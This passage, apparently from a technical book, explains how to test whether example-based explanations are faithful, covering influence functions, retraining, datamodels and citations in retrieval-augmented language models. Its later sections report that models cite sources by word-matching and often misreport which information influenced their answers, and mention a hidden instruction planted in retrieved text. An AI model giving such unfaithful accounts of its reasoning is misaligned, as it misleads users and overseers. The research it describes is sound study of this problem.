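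If the model grants the applicant at 5.4 a loan, the cosines are 0.9999 for case 5, 0.998 for case 8, 0.997 for case 9, and negative for the three refusals. If it refuses her, every sign flips and the most similar case is the refusal at 3, with a cosine of 0.990. Either way, the explanation matches the model's decision because the method starts from that decision.

This measure can pass the randomisation test even when the model affects the choice of cases only through its yes-or-no decision. An untrained logistic model ranks the six cases in the same order as the trained one if it also grants the loan, giving a correlation of 1, and in reverse order if it refuses, giving -1. If the two models disagree on half of the applicants, the average correlation is 0, which looks like a perfect pass. The measure may be more informative for deep networks, whose gradients change much more during training,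 but this is a good reason to check the correlations for individual queries as well as their average.

The identical-class test is also uninformative when the network makes a mistake for an odd reason. Suppose a language model is judging whether one sentence implies another, and it wrongly answers "yes" for "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" because they share all their words. Any training pair labelled "yes" passes the test, even a pair with no words in common, which would not show that the shared words caused the mistake.

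Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether methods could reveal that BERT's errors came from relying on word overlap. For sentence pairs that BERT had misjudged for this reason, they measured the word overlap in the training pair that each method ranked highest. The overlap averaged 0.56 for the nearest last-layer embedding and 0.55 for gradient cosine, but only 0.43 for influence functions and 0.39 for embeddings from a separate language model. Randomly chosen pairs averaged 0.40.

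This test is more relevant to faithfulness than the class tests because the researchers had a good idea of why the model was wrong. Engel and colleagues put yellow squares on training pictures for the same purpose. A bank could also plant a flaw in a set of files and train a copy of its network on them, though finding it would only show that the method can find flaws of that kind.

The subclass test can also penalise a faithful explanation. If a network treats cats and frogs alike, it is accurate to explain its answer for a cat by showing a frog. Hanawa and colleagues checked for this by plotting the networks' internal representations. The original classes were fairly distinct for the digits and one set of texts, but only vaguely distinct for CIFAR-10 and the other set of texts. Some failures on those last two datasets may therefore come from the network rather than the measure.

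### Same case, same decision

If a bank explains its decisions on two applicants by showing them the same case, both should have received the same decision. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call this property consistency. For a query x, it is the probability that another input with the same explanation as x also gets the same decision. The consistency of the whole method is the average of this probability over all queries.

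In the loan example, case 5 is the nearest case for every score from 4 to 6.5. If applicants are spread evenly over this range, all of them get a loan under one-nearest-neighbour, but only the 73% who score above 4.67 get one under the line. For the applicant at 5.4, the explanation "a borrower with a score of 5 got a loan" therefore has a consistency of 100% under one-nearest-neighbour and 73% under the line. For an applicant at 4.5, who is refused under the line, the same case has a consistency of 27%. The average consistency under the line for everyone shown case 5 is 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%.

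An overall average can hide inconsistency near the decision boundary. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the method's overall consistency is 90%, but the failures all involve the one case next to the boundary, where applicants have most reason to ask for an explanation. For each of the other five cases, all the applicants shown that case get the same decision.

The result also depends on who applies. If all the applicants shown case 5 had scores between 4 and 5, the line would grant loans to only a third of them, and the consistency for a successful applicant would fall from 73% to 33%. Similarly, when Dasgupta and colleagues divided census records into two populations, one of the four methods they tried was the most consistent on the first population and another was the most consistent on the second. They advise checking an explanation method on the people it will be used for before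 using it.

Sufficiency, their other measure, covers everyone to whom an explanation applies, even those who were given a different one. This requires a rule for when a case applies to an applicant. The rule could be that the case must be the nearest one to the applicant, but a reader can't check that without the whole archive. A rule that the applicant must be within a fixed distance of the case is easier to check.

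Suppose readers apply case 5 to everyone within 1 point of it. One-nearest-neighbour grants loans to all applicants between 4 and 6, and the line grants them to 67%. Among applicants within 2 points, one-nearest-neighbour grants loans to 75% and the line to 58%. So even an explanation that names the case the model used can mislead readers who apply it too broadly. The bank could prevent some of these mistakes by stating how close an applicant has to be to the case for it to apply.

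Consistency and sufficiency are both easy to satisfy without explaining anything. A bank could show case 9 to everyone who gets a loan and case 1 to everyone who doesn't. Consistency would be perfect for any model, and sufficiency would be perfect for the line, since it grants loans to everyone near 9 and refuses everyone near 1. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that an explanation describes a property of the query it explains, so the bank would also need to check that the case applies to the applicant who receives it. Case 9 would fail that check for the applicant at 5.4, who is 3.6 points away.

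Consistency also doesn't depend on the outcome recorded for the case. If the bank explained every loan by citing the refusal at 3, its explanations would be perfectly consistent but make no sense, so the identical-class test is still needed. Because consistency depends only on decisions, the rule that grants every loan above 4 also scores 100%, even though it uses no cases.

To estimate consistency, the bank finds, for each applicant, the others who were shown the same case and calculates the share who got the same decision. This requires enough applicants for the explanations to repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues count an applicant with a unique explanation as zero, so the estimate can be far too low. They tried using decision trees to explain the trees' own decisions, where the true consistency is 100%. With 2,048 possible explanations, they needed 4,300 records for the estimate to reach 90%.

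This is a serious limitation for a bank with thousands of old files, especially if each explanation consists of five cases, because the same five may never appear together again. Grouping similar explanations helps, but how they are grouped then affects the result. For one method that scores features, different groupings of the scores gave estimates from 0.11 to 0.95 on the same census data.

### Why one score is not enough

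In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They studied explanations that score or select features, not cases. One test deletes the selected words from a text and checks whether the model's score falls. Another keeps only those words and checks whether the score stays high. This second test is also called sufficiency, but it isn't the measure Dasgupta and colleagues use. Suppose a film review contains both "excellent" and "superb", and either word is enough for the model to rate it positive. An explanation that selects only "excellent" fails the first test, because "superb" keeps the score high, but passes the second.

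One argument is that these tests disagree because each assumes the explanation makes a different claim. If an explanation selects the word "excellent", it could mean that the model needed the word to make its prediction or that the word alone was enough. We have to decide which it means before we can judge whether the explanation is accurate.

Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, listing the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values splits the 4 into 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the unlisted problems would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the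 listed ones. If the record of her credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The notice reasonably reflects how responsibility for the score divides among the factors, but it is a poor guide to what she should look at first.

Case-based methods also rank differently depending on the test. On the digits, influence functions and gradient similarity reversed order between the test for matching classes and the test for finding changed labels. Averaging the two results would give both methods a middling score and hide what each is good for.

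A bank should therefore decide what its letters claim before it chooses a test. If a letter says that applicants within 1 point of an earlier borrower get the same decision, the bank can check this directly by measuring sufficiency at that distance. If the letter says that the network treats the two applications alike, the bank needs a measure of similarity that passes the randomisation test and, preferably, has revealed a known flaw. If the letter says that the applicant would have been refused without the earlier borrower's file, these tests are not enough, because none of them removes that file's effect on the trained network.

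## Testing an explanation by removing cases and retraining

If a bank says that an applicant got a loan because of an earlier borrower's file, it can retrain the model without that file and run the application through the new model. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining, and it measures how much the earlier file influenced the decision.

Suppose the bank in the loan example deletes case 5. For the applicant at 5.4, the nearest remaining case is the refusal at 3, which is 2.4 away, while the loan at 8 is 2.6 away, so one-nearest-neighbour refuses her. The refitted line is 0.293x - 1.549. Its output for her falls from 0.22 to 0.035, so she still narrowly gets the loan. The explanation "We would have refused you without this borrower's file" is therefore true if the bank uses one-nearest-neighbour, but not if it uses the line.

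Now suppose the archive holds two identical copies of case 5. Deleting one makes no difference to one-nearest-neighbour, which uses the other, but it lowers the line's output from 0.352 to 0.22, even though the line uses no files when it produces an output. Removing a case can therefore show whether an output depends on that case having been in the training data, but not whether the model retrieved the case to produce the output.

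The effect of removing a case also differs from its weight in a sum over cases. The loan at 8 has the second-largest weight in the line's output for this applicant, yet deleting it doesn't move the line, because the line already passes through that point. The loan at 9 was a success, but it pulls the line down, so deleting it raises her output slightly, to 0.361.

### Estimating the effect of a removal

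A bank with thousands of files can't retrain a large network once for each of them. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result from the trained model alone. The effect of removing a case is approximately

change in the query's loss ≈ (1/n) g(query) · H⁻¹ g(case).

Here n is the number of training cases. The gradient g(case) measures how the loss on the case changes as the model's weights change. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over all the cases curves as the weights change. The sharper the curve in a given direction, the less removing one case moves the weights in that direction. Multiplying g(case) by the inverse of H therefore estimates how far the weights would move without the case. The dot product with g(query) converts that movement into a change in the query's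 loss. If the result is positive, removing the case would make the model worse on the query, so the case was helpful.

Without H⁻¹, the formula is the dot product of gradients, one of the similarity measures that Hanawa and colleagues tested. Koh and Liang showed the effect of H⁻¹ using a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images with the query's label were harmful, but leaving out H⁻¹ made every image with that label look helpful and every other image look harmful.

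The next table compares the formula with actual retraining for the loan line. It uses the line's output instead of the loss for the applicant at 5.4.

| Deleted case | Outcome | Output after refitting | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refused | 0.200 | -0.020 | -0.012 |
| 2 | refused | 0.257 | +0.037 | +0.026 |
| 3 | refused | 0.312 | +0.092 | +0.072 |
| 5 | granted | 0.035 | -0.185 | -0.154 |
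| 8 | granted | 0.220 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | granted | 0.361 | +0.141 | +0.068 |

Every estimate has the right sign but is too small. The formula calculates the effect of reducing a case's weight very slightly, then extrapolates linearly to full deletion. But the case constrains the line less as its weight shrinks, so the last part of the reduction moves the line further than the first. This matters most for case 9, which constrains the line most. In an archive of thousands of files, each file constrains a simple model like this much less, and the error is usually small.

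Koh and Liang found that the estimated effects of removing single training images closely matched the actual effects for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. They compared the two for the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. They retrained the network by continuing from its trained weights without the removed image, because starting from scratch each time would have taken too much computation.

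One of their experiments shows how this can help a developer. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. The researchers then deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four, and the retrained model made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. Its coefficients didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated each training patient's influence on one of the mistakes, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

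Measuring influence can also reveal differences between models that give the same answer. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both recognised a picture of a fish. The first was a support vector machine with a kernel that falls off with distance. Training pictures had less influence on it the more their pixels differed from the test picture's, and among the similar ones, fish mostly helped and dogs mostly hurt, as in a nearest-neighbour vote. The second was a neural network with only its last layer trained on the task. Influence on the network was much less related to pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training pictures were dogs that looked very different from the test fish. If a bank sent applicants the most influential files, some might likewise seem unrelated to their applications.

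### When the estimates disagree with retraining

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much this matters. For each network, they picked the test picture with the highest loss and the 40 training pictures with the largest estimated influence on it. They removed each training picture in turn, trained briefly from the existing weights, and compared how the actual and estimated effects ranked the pictures. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

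| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with 2,600 weights | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The estimates got worse as the networks got deeper. Their accuracy also depended on training settings unrelated to the case being explained. For a tiny network that classifies irises, the rank correlation was 0.97 with the penalty on large weights and 0.51 without it. Accuracy also varied between cases, and for the small digit network the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test picture. An applicant therefore couldn't rely on an estimate just because the method had worked for someone else.

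On ImageNet, both correlations that Basu and colleagues measured were below 0.15, but this may be partly due to the retraining. When they trained the network for two more passes through all 1.2 million pictures, without removing any, the loss on one of the two test pictures fell by 0.679. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of removing a single picture. Basu and colleagues suggest that removing groups of cases would give a more reliable reference.

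Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the disagreement down into five sources:

- **Starting point.** Retraining from scratch can end in a different solution from retraining that starts at the current weights. The formula describes only what happens near the current weights.
- **Damping.** To make H invertible, practitioners add a constant to its diagonal. This has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the current weights.
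- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, retraining without a case also continues the unfinished learning, and much of the change has nothing to do with the case.
- **Straight-line approximation.** The formula extends a tiny change to a full removal, as it did for case 9.
- **Approximate arithmetic.** H is too large to invert exactly for most networks, so programs approximate the result.

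The starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining across a range of tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula instead gives a fairly accurate estimate of what would happen if someone adjusted the trained network to do worse on one case while keeping its weights, and its predictions on the training data, close to their current values. They call this the proximal Bregman response function. For handwritten digits, they compared the influence estimates with three kinds of actual result.

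| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | Adjusting the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | -0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | -0.07 | -0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | -0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The figures are rank correlations based on only 20 removals per network, so individual values are imprecise, but those in the last column are consistently much higher than those in the first. The values for retraining are lower than most of those in Basu and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because Bae and colleagues removed cases at random. Basu and colleagues also found that the estimates were much less accurate for cases with little influence.

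Bae and colleagues argue that the adjusted network is a good enough reference for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled cases. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same reinterpretation for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which estimates the influence of groups of cases, evaluates its estimates against the adjusted network instead of a retrained one. This is reasonable, but it changes what a bank can say. With an accurate estimate, the bank could say that making the current network forget a borrower, with its other answers held nearly fixed, would lower the applicant's score, but not that it would have refused her if that borrower had never applied.

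### Predicting the results of other training sets

A more direct approach is to predict what a model would output if it had been trained on a different selection of cases. Researchers call such a predictor a datamodel. The simplest kind gives each case a score for a particular query and adds up the scores of the cases in the training set.

The usual test is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. The tester draws many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a new model on each. For each query, the score is

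rank correlation between Σ τᵢ (over the cases i in the subset) and the retrained model's output,

where τᵢ is the score of case i. The tester then averages the result over the queries.

For the loan line, leaving out each of the six cases in turn gives six small subsets. The influence estimates rank the resulting outputs correctly except that they swap cases 3 and 9, so the rank correlation is 0.94. The estimate for case 9 is off by half, but the rank correlation barely reflects this error. A bank that wants to know whether deleting a case would reverse a decision also needs the sizes of the effects to be right.

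Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, report much higher scores for neural networks than earlier methods achieved. Their method also estimates the effect of a tiny change in a case's weight and scales it up linearly, but it calculates that effect exactly by working back through every training step, instead of approximating it from the finished network. They repeatedly removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and retrained a ResNet-9 each time. MAGIC's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, trained on instructions and responses, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

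Independent work broadly supports these results. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for such methods, describes a test on the language model GPT-2 with 50 queries and 400 retrainings. MAGIC and two approximate methods scored comparably to what their developers had reported. Each query needs its own pass back through the training, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one pass can predict the effect of removing any subset of the cases.

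MAGIC is accurate only if the training procedure responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Many standard procedures don't, so developers may have to modify theirs. They also need to be able to repeat the original training exactly, so a bank that bought a finished network from a supplier could not use the method. The main tests removed hundreds of pictures at a time, and the effect of that is easier to measure than the effect of removing the single file that a bank might mention in a letter.

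### Random seeds and the stage of training

Two networks trained on identical data usually differ, because training begins with random weights and takes the cases in a random order. A program controls both with a number called a random seed. Ilyas and Engstrom divide a predictor's average squared error into two parts:

(prediction - average output over seeds)² + variance of the output over seeds.

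A better predictor can reduce only the first part. Suppose that half the variation among retrained networks comes from the choice of data and half from the seeds. Even perfect predictions of each subset's average output would then correlate at only 0.71 with the individual results. If the tester trained four networks on each subset and averaged their outputs, the correlation would rise to 0.89. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this noise, so that a method doesn't get a low score just because the tester ran few retrainings.

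Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by fixing the seed, so their predictions concern what one particular network would have become with different data. This is what matters to an applicant, since one particular network decided on her loan. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank's training procedure tends to rely on certain borrowers should average over many seeds instead. If deleting a file reverses a decision with one seed but not with the next, the reversal is better evidence of unstable training than of the file's influence.

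A case's influence can also depend on how long training has lasted. In the logistic model of the loan cases that started with a slope and intercept of zero, leaving out case 9 makes the output for the applicant at 5.4 less than half as large after the first training step. With more training, the boundary approaches 4 with or without case 9, so the case hardly matters to later versions of the model. Yan and colleagues cite several recent studies in which attributions changed with the stage of training, the size of the model and the behaviour under study.

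Adding up scores can't represent cases that substitute for each other, even if every score is measured perfectly. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The output is 1 if the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Removing any single group from the full set changes nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives all four a score of zero. But removing groups 1 and 2 together reduces the output to 0. Similarly, under one-nearest-neighbour, deleting either of the two copies of case 5 has no effect, but deleting both gets the applicant refused.

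### From a ranking to a few cases

An influence method ranks every case in the training data, but a reader can look at only a few. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, give two reasons to doubt that showing the top five or ten works. The highest-ranked cases are often outliers that strongly influence many queries, and they may also be near copies of each other, so a second one adds nothing.

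One proposed method judges the selected cases together, without retraining. It tries to reconstruct the query's gradient as a weighted average of the selected cases' gradients, with weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1. The score compares the squared length of the query's gradient with the squared error of the reconstruction, in decibels. A score of 0 means that the reconstruction is no closer to the query's gradient than a list of zeros would be.

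For example, suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), which has a squared length of 2. A single case with the gradient (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 1, for a score of 3 decibels. Adding a second case with the gradient (0, 1) halves the error and raises the score to 6 decibels. Adding a copy of the first case instead would leave the score at 3 decibels.

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small language models (Olmo 2 and Llama 3.2, with about a billion weights each, and Qwen 2.5, with half a billion) on Tülu 3, a large collection of instructions and responses. They ranked 86,600 of the training texts for each of 1,000 queries. Two of the three ranking methods use gradients: DataInf, which approximates influence functions, and LESS, which measures how similar the gradients are. The third, BM25, scores texts by the words they share with the query and doesn't use the model. The table gives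 average scores in decibels for selections of ten texts.

| Selection rule | DataInf and LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential | -22.9 to -22.3 | 22.2 |
| Most helpful | -21.8 to -21.5 | – |
| Random | -2.6 | -2.6 |
| Least influential | -0.1 | -1.0 |
| Most influential, balanced with coverage | -20.3 to -20.2 | 30.0 |

For BM25, "most influential" means the greatest overlap in words. With the gradient methods, showing the ten highest-ranked texts was much worse than showing ten random ones, and the ten lowest-ranked texts scored best. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the least influential texts fit the model's answer better than the others do because removing them is least likely to disturb it.

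The scoring rule may be part of the reason. Because the weights must add up to 1, the average can't shrink a gradient that is much too long. In the small example, a single case with the gradient (10, 0) would score -16 decibels, although it points in the same direction as (1, 0), which scored 3. A case with the gradient (0.01, 0) would score almost exactly 0. The top of an influence ranking tends to contain cases with long gradients, and the bottom may contain cases with gradients close to zero. The least influential texts could therefore score about 0 without being good explanations, because they contribute almost nothing.

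The proposed remedy picks texts one at a time from the 100 highest-ranked. Each pick is the text that best balances its own influence with how well it represents those of the 100 that earlier picks don't cover. This removed some of the near copies and improved the gradient methods' scores by about two decibels, but left them far below random choice. It helped BM25 more, raising its score from 22 to 30 decibels.

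To check the measure, the researchers trained each model for one more step on the selected texts and recorded whether this made its original answer more likely than a step on random texts did. The score had almost no correlation with this effect across all selections (0.09), but the correlation was 0.58 among selections that scored above 0. High scores thus seem to be informative, while differences between low scores mean little. Schoenegger and Roth also stress that relevance is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it. BM25, for example, scored well without using the model.

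### Sets of cases that reverse a decision

Another way to choose a small set is to look for cases whose removal would reverse the decision, a task Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023. An applicant could use such a set to contest a refusal, for example by showing that the refusal depended on files with errors.

For the applicant at 5.4, deleting case 5 is enough to reverse the decision under one-nearest-neighbour. No single deletion reverses the line's decision, but deleting either of two pairs does. The output is -0.053 without cases 5 and 8, and -0.032 without cases 5 and 1. Deleting case 8 alone has no effect, so a search for individually influential cases would miss the first pair. The second pair includes a refusal, which would be a strange case to cite in a letter explaining why the bank granted a loan. Adding up the individual effects would have wrongly predicted an output above zero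 for both pairs. Since the two pairs are equally small, the bank has no basis for calling one of them the reason for the decision.

Yang and colleagues developed two algorithms for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. The fast one uses influence functions to estimate how much removing a set of training cases would change the predicted probability. The slow one starts with all the training data and repeatedly tries to make the set smaller. Su and colleagues compared both with their own search, using wrapper boxes built on DeBERTa embeddings. Their search removes cases with the same label as the prediction, starting with the most similar, until the decision changes. It then looks for a smaller set among those it removed.

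The table shows how often each method found a set that really did reverse the decision, and the median size of those sets.

| Classifier and search | ToxiGen: success | ToxiGen: median size | e-SNLI: success | e-SNLI: median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, fast | 27.1% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,447 |
| Logistic regression, slow | 26.5% | 33 | 0.1% | 2 |
| kNN | 100% | 211 | 100% | 78 |
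| Decision tree | 12.0% | 24 | 3.2% | 89 |
| Clusters | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |

On e-SNLI, Yang and colleagues' algorithms returned a set for about 90% of the queries, but removing it almost never changed the decision. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they designed the algorithms for two possible outcomes and e-SNLI has three. Su and colleagues also suspect that the uneven mix of labels in ToxiGen worsened the algorithms' results on that dataset. The search for wrapper boxes checks each removal directly, so any set it returns is certain to change the decision, while the other algorithms rely on estimates. The decision tree did badly because the search could only remove cases from the query's own leaf.

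The kNN results show that a model can consult a case without depending on it. Only five training texts vote on each decision, but reversing a typical decision on ToxiGen required removing 211. Whenever the search removed a voter, the next most similar text took its place, usually with the same label. The five voters alone don't show how many other texts would have supported the same decision. A large set can be reassuring, as Su and colleagues point out, because it means that the decision doesn't depend on a few files, but it is much less useful to an applicant who has to read them all.

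All these tests rebuilt only the simple classifier and kept the embedding, which DeBERTa had learned from all the texts. So they don't show what would have happened if DeBERTa had never seen the removed texts.

### Removing whole neighbourhoods

If similar cases can stand in for each other, removing them all at once is a better test of whether a model relies on them. Hu, Tang and colleagues did this with arithmetic in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024). They laid out addition problems on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, and removed a square from it. They then trained transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) on the remaining sums and tested them on the missing ones. Accuracy dropped inside the square, although the same kind of model did well when the missing sums were scattered at random. A model that had learned the rules of addition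 should have done well on both tests.

Hu and colleagues concluded that transformers do arithmetic by case-based reasoning, meaning that they rely on similar examples from training. Writing out the intermediate steps did not prevent this. The finding is good evidence that the models depended on nearby examples, and removing whole squares deals with the problem of duplicates. It does not show that the models looked anything up, because a flexible curve fitted to a set of points can also go badly wrong in the middle of a gap without storing any of the points.

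The dependence isn't inevitable either. Hu and colleagues trained language models to recite explicit rules and follow them step by step. Models trained this way on numbers of up to five digits added numbers of up to 12 digits with more than 95% accuracy.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how language models do arithmetic internally and found neither a general procedure for addition nor a store of remembered sums. Much of the models' accuracy came from a combination of simple heuristics in individual neurons, some of which respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Heuristics like these could explain why removing all the examples from a region makes a model fail there, since training would have done little to adjust the heuristics for that region.

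## Examples retrieved into a language model's prompt

A language model starts from a text called a prompt and writes one token at a time, choosing each from the probabilities it computes for all possible next tokens. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds documents or solved examples related to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Suppose a bank's loan assistant works this way. For the applicant who scores 5.4, the search finds the file of the applicant who scored 5 and received a loan. The assistant then recommends a loan and cites that file.

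The file was part of the assistant's input when it decided, so the bank can remove or change the file and rerun the assistant within seconds. Measuring the influence of a training case requires retraining the model or estimating the result of doing so. But the assistant may not have used the file, even though it was in the input. It might have recommended the loan because of what it learned in training, then cited the file because it fitted.

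### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may answer from memory and then cite a retrieved document that says so. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the answer did not come from the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Some systems always do this, because they write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards.

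A faithful citation should pass at least two tests. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it in a different way. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer doesn't change, the citation shouldn't change either.

The researchers tried a version of the second test on Command R+, which Cohere trained to cite its sources. The model answered real users' questions using five Wikipedia passages. They took a phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase alone to a different passage, and asked the question again. The new answer contained the same phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was a random one, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant without citing it, and 55% if the model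 had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but that figure is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that misrepresent the model. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ chooses citations partly by matching words. It doesn't show whether the passages the model originally cited had affected its answers, because the researchers didn't remove those passages.

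### Deleting or altering a document

The next test is to delete the cited document, but this can fail when another document contains the same information. Suppose the search also finds a branch report that mentions the loan granted at 5. The bank runs its assistant with both documents, with each one alone, and with neither.

| Documents in the prompt | Probability of recommending a loan |
|---|---|
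| File and report | 90% |
| File only | 90% |
| Report only | 90% |
| Neither | 20% |

Deleting either document alone doesn't change the recommendation, so a bank that tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. But deleting both reverses it. Duplicate training files cause the same problem for leave-one-out retraining, but trying every combination is much easier with documents in a prompt. Two documents require only four prompts, though 20 would require more than a million.

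Altering a document tests something different from deleting it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open language models simple factual questions, each with a one-sentence document, and told them to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what they had learned. Asked for the capital of France, a model would typically answer "Paris" whether the document said so or concerned something else, but "Tokyo" if the document said Tokyo. Deletion would show that the model didn't need the true document, and alteration would show that it would have followed a false one. A bank should therefore delete a file to test the claim "we would have refused you without this file", but change the outcome recorded in it to test the claim "we would have refused you if this borrower had been refused".

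Edits that shouldn't change the answer are also informative. According to *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), paraphrasing the evidence or adding something irrelevant should not change a supported answer, while deleting the evidence or changing a value, a relation or the scope of a claim should. This is a good standard for a system that should answer only from its documents, but a model that is also allowed to use what it learned in training may reasonably keep its answer after a deletion.

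### Scoring many sentences at once

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid trying every combination by sampling some at random. Their method starts from an answer the model has already given and splits the retrieved text into sentences. In each trial, it keeps or deletes every sentence with equal probability and computes the probability p that the model would give the same answer. It converts p into log-odds, log(p / (1 - p)), which can take any value, and fits the surrogate

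log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The lasso, the fitting method, sets most of the weights to zero. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so this method can work with few trials. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

For the bank's two documents, an ordinary least-squares fit to all four combinations gives b = -0.49 and a weight of 1.79 for each document. This credits both documents, an improvement on deleting them one at a time. But the surrogate predicts a probability of 96% with both documents, 79% with one and 38% with neither. Like a sum of scores for training cases, it can't represent the fact that either document alone is enough. Someone who saw a score of 1.79 beside the file would therefore wrongly expect its deletion to lower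 the probability.

Real documents may overlap less than these. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, using two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. Deleting the sentences it ranked highest generally lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as deleting those chosen by other methods. One of these other methods chose the sentences whose embeddings were most similar to the answer, as one might when looking for a plausible citation. In another test, the researchers hid in the retrieved text an instruction that controlled the model's answer, and the method ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

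The method can also find a document that the model misread. If the assistant recommended a loan because it mistook a refusal for a grant, no file would support the recommendation, but deleting the misread file would still change the recommendation's probability. The main drawback is the amount of computation required. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that a surrogate of this kind is specific to one example, so the bank would need a new set of trials for every letter.

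### Asking the model what it relied on

Asking the assistant whether it relied on the file would take less work. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) checked such reports by removing the information and asking the question four more times. The study counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the answer it supported, but gave that answer at most once in the four attempts without it. It counted the information as non-influential if the model had not originally given that answer, or gave it at least three times without the information. It left out the remaining cases.

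Eleven leading models answered quiz questions after a user had suggested an answer. The researchers scored each model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it credited and the share of non-influential ones it didn't credit, so guessing would score 0.50. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine credited at most 31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of the non-influential ones.

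A model can also make the opposite error and credit a retrieved passage that did not influence its answer. When the small open model Qwen3-8B answered science questions with passages that argued for a wrong answer, it credited the passage in 98% of the cases where the passage influenced the answer and 65% of the cases where it did not. A citation from this model is therefore weak evidence that it needed the passage. Its reports improved after the researchers trained it on its own answers, with each statement about sources rewritten to match the removal test. The score for reports on passages rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, but training on user suggestions alone made these reports worse.

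The removal test can wrongly count a file as influential. If an assistant recommended a loan half the time, whatever its prompt contained, this would happen by chance in 16% of cases. The test can also miss a real effect. If a file raised the probability of the assistant recommending a loan from 80% to 99%, the test would usually count it as non-influential, because the assistant would usually recommend the loan without it. Zhou and colleagues accept that information can reinforce an answer without changing it. Comparing probabilities, as ContextCite does, would detect such reinforcement.

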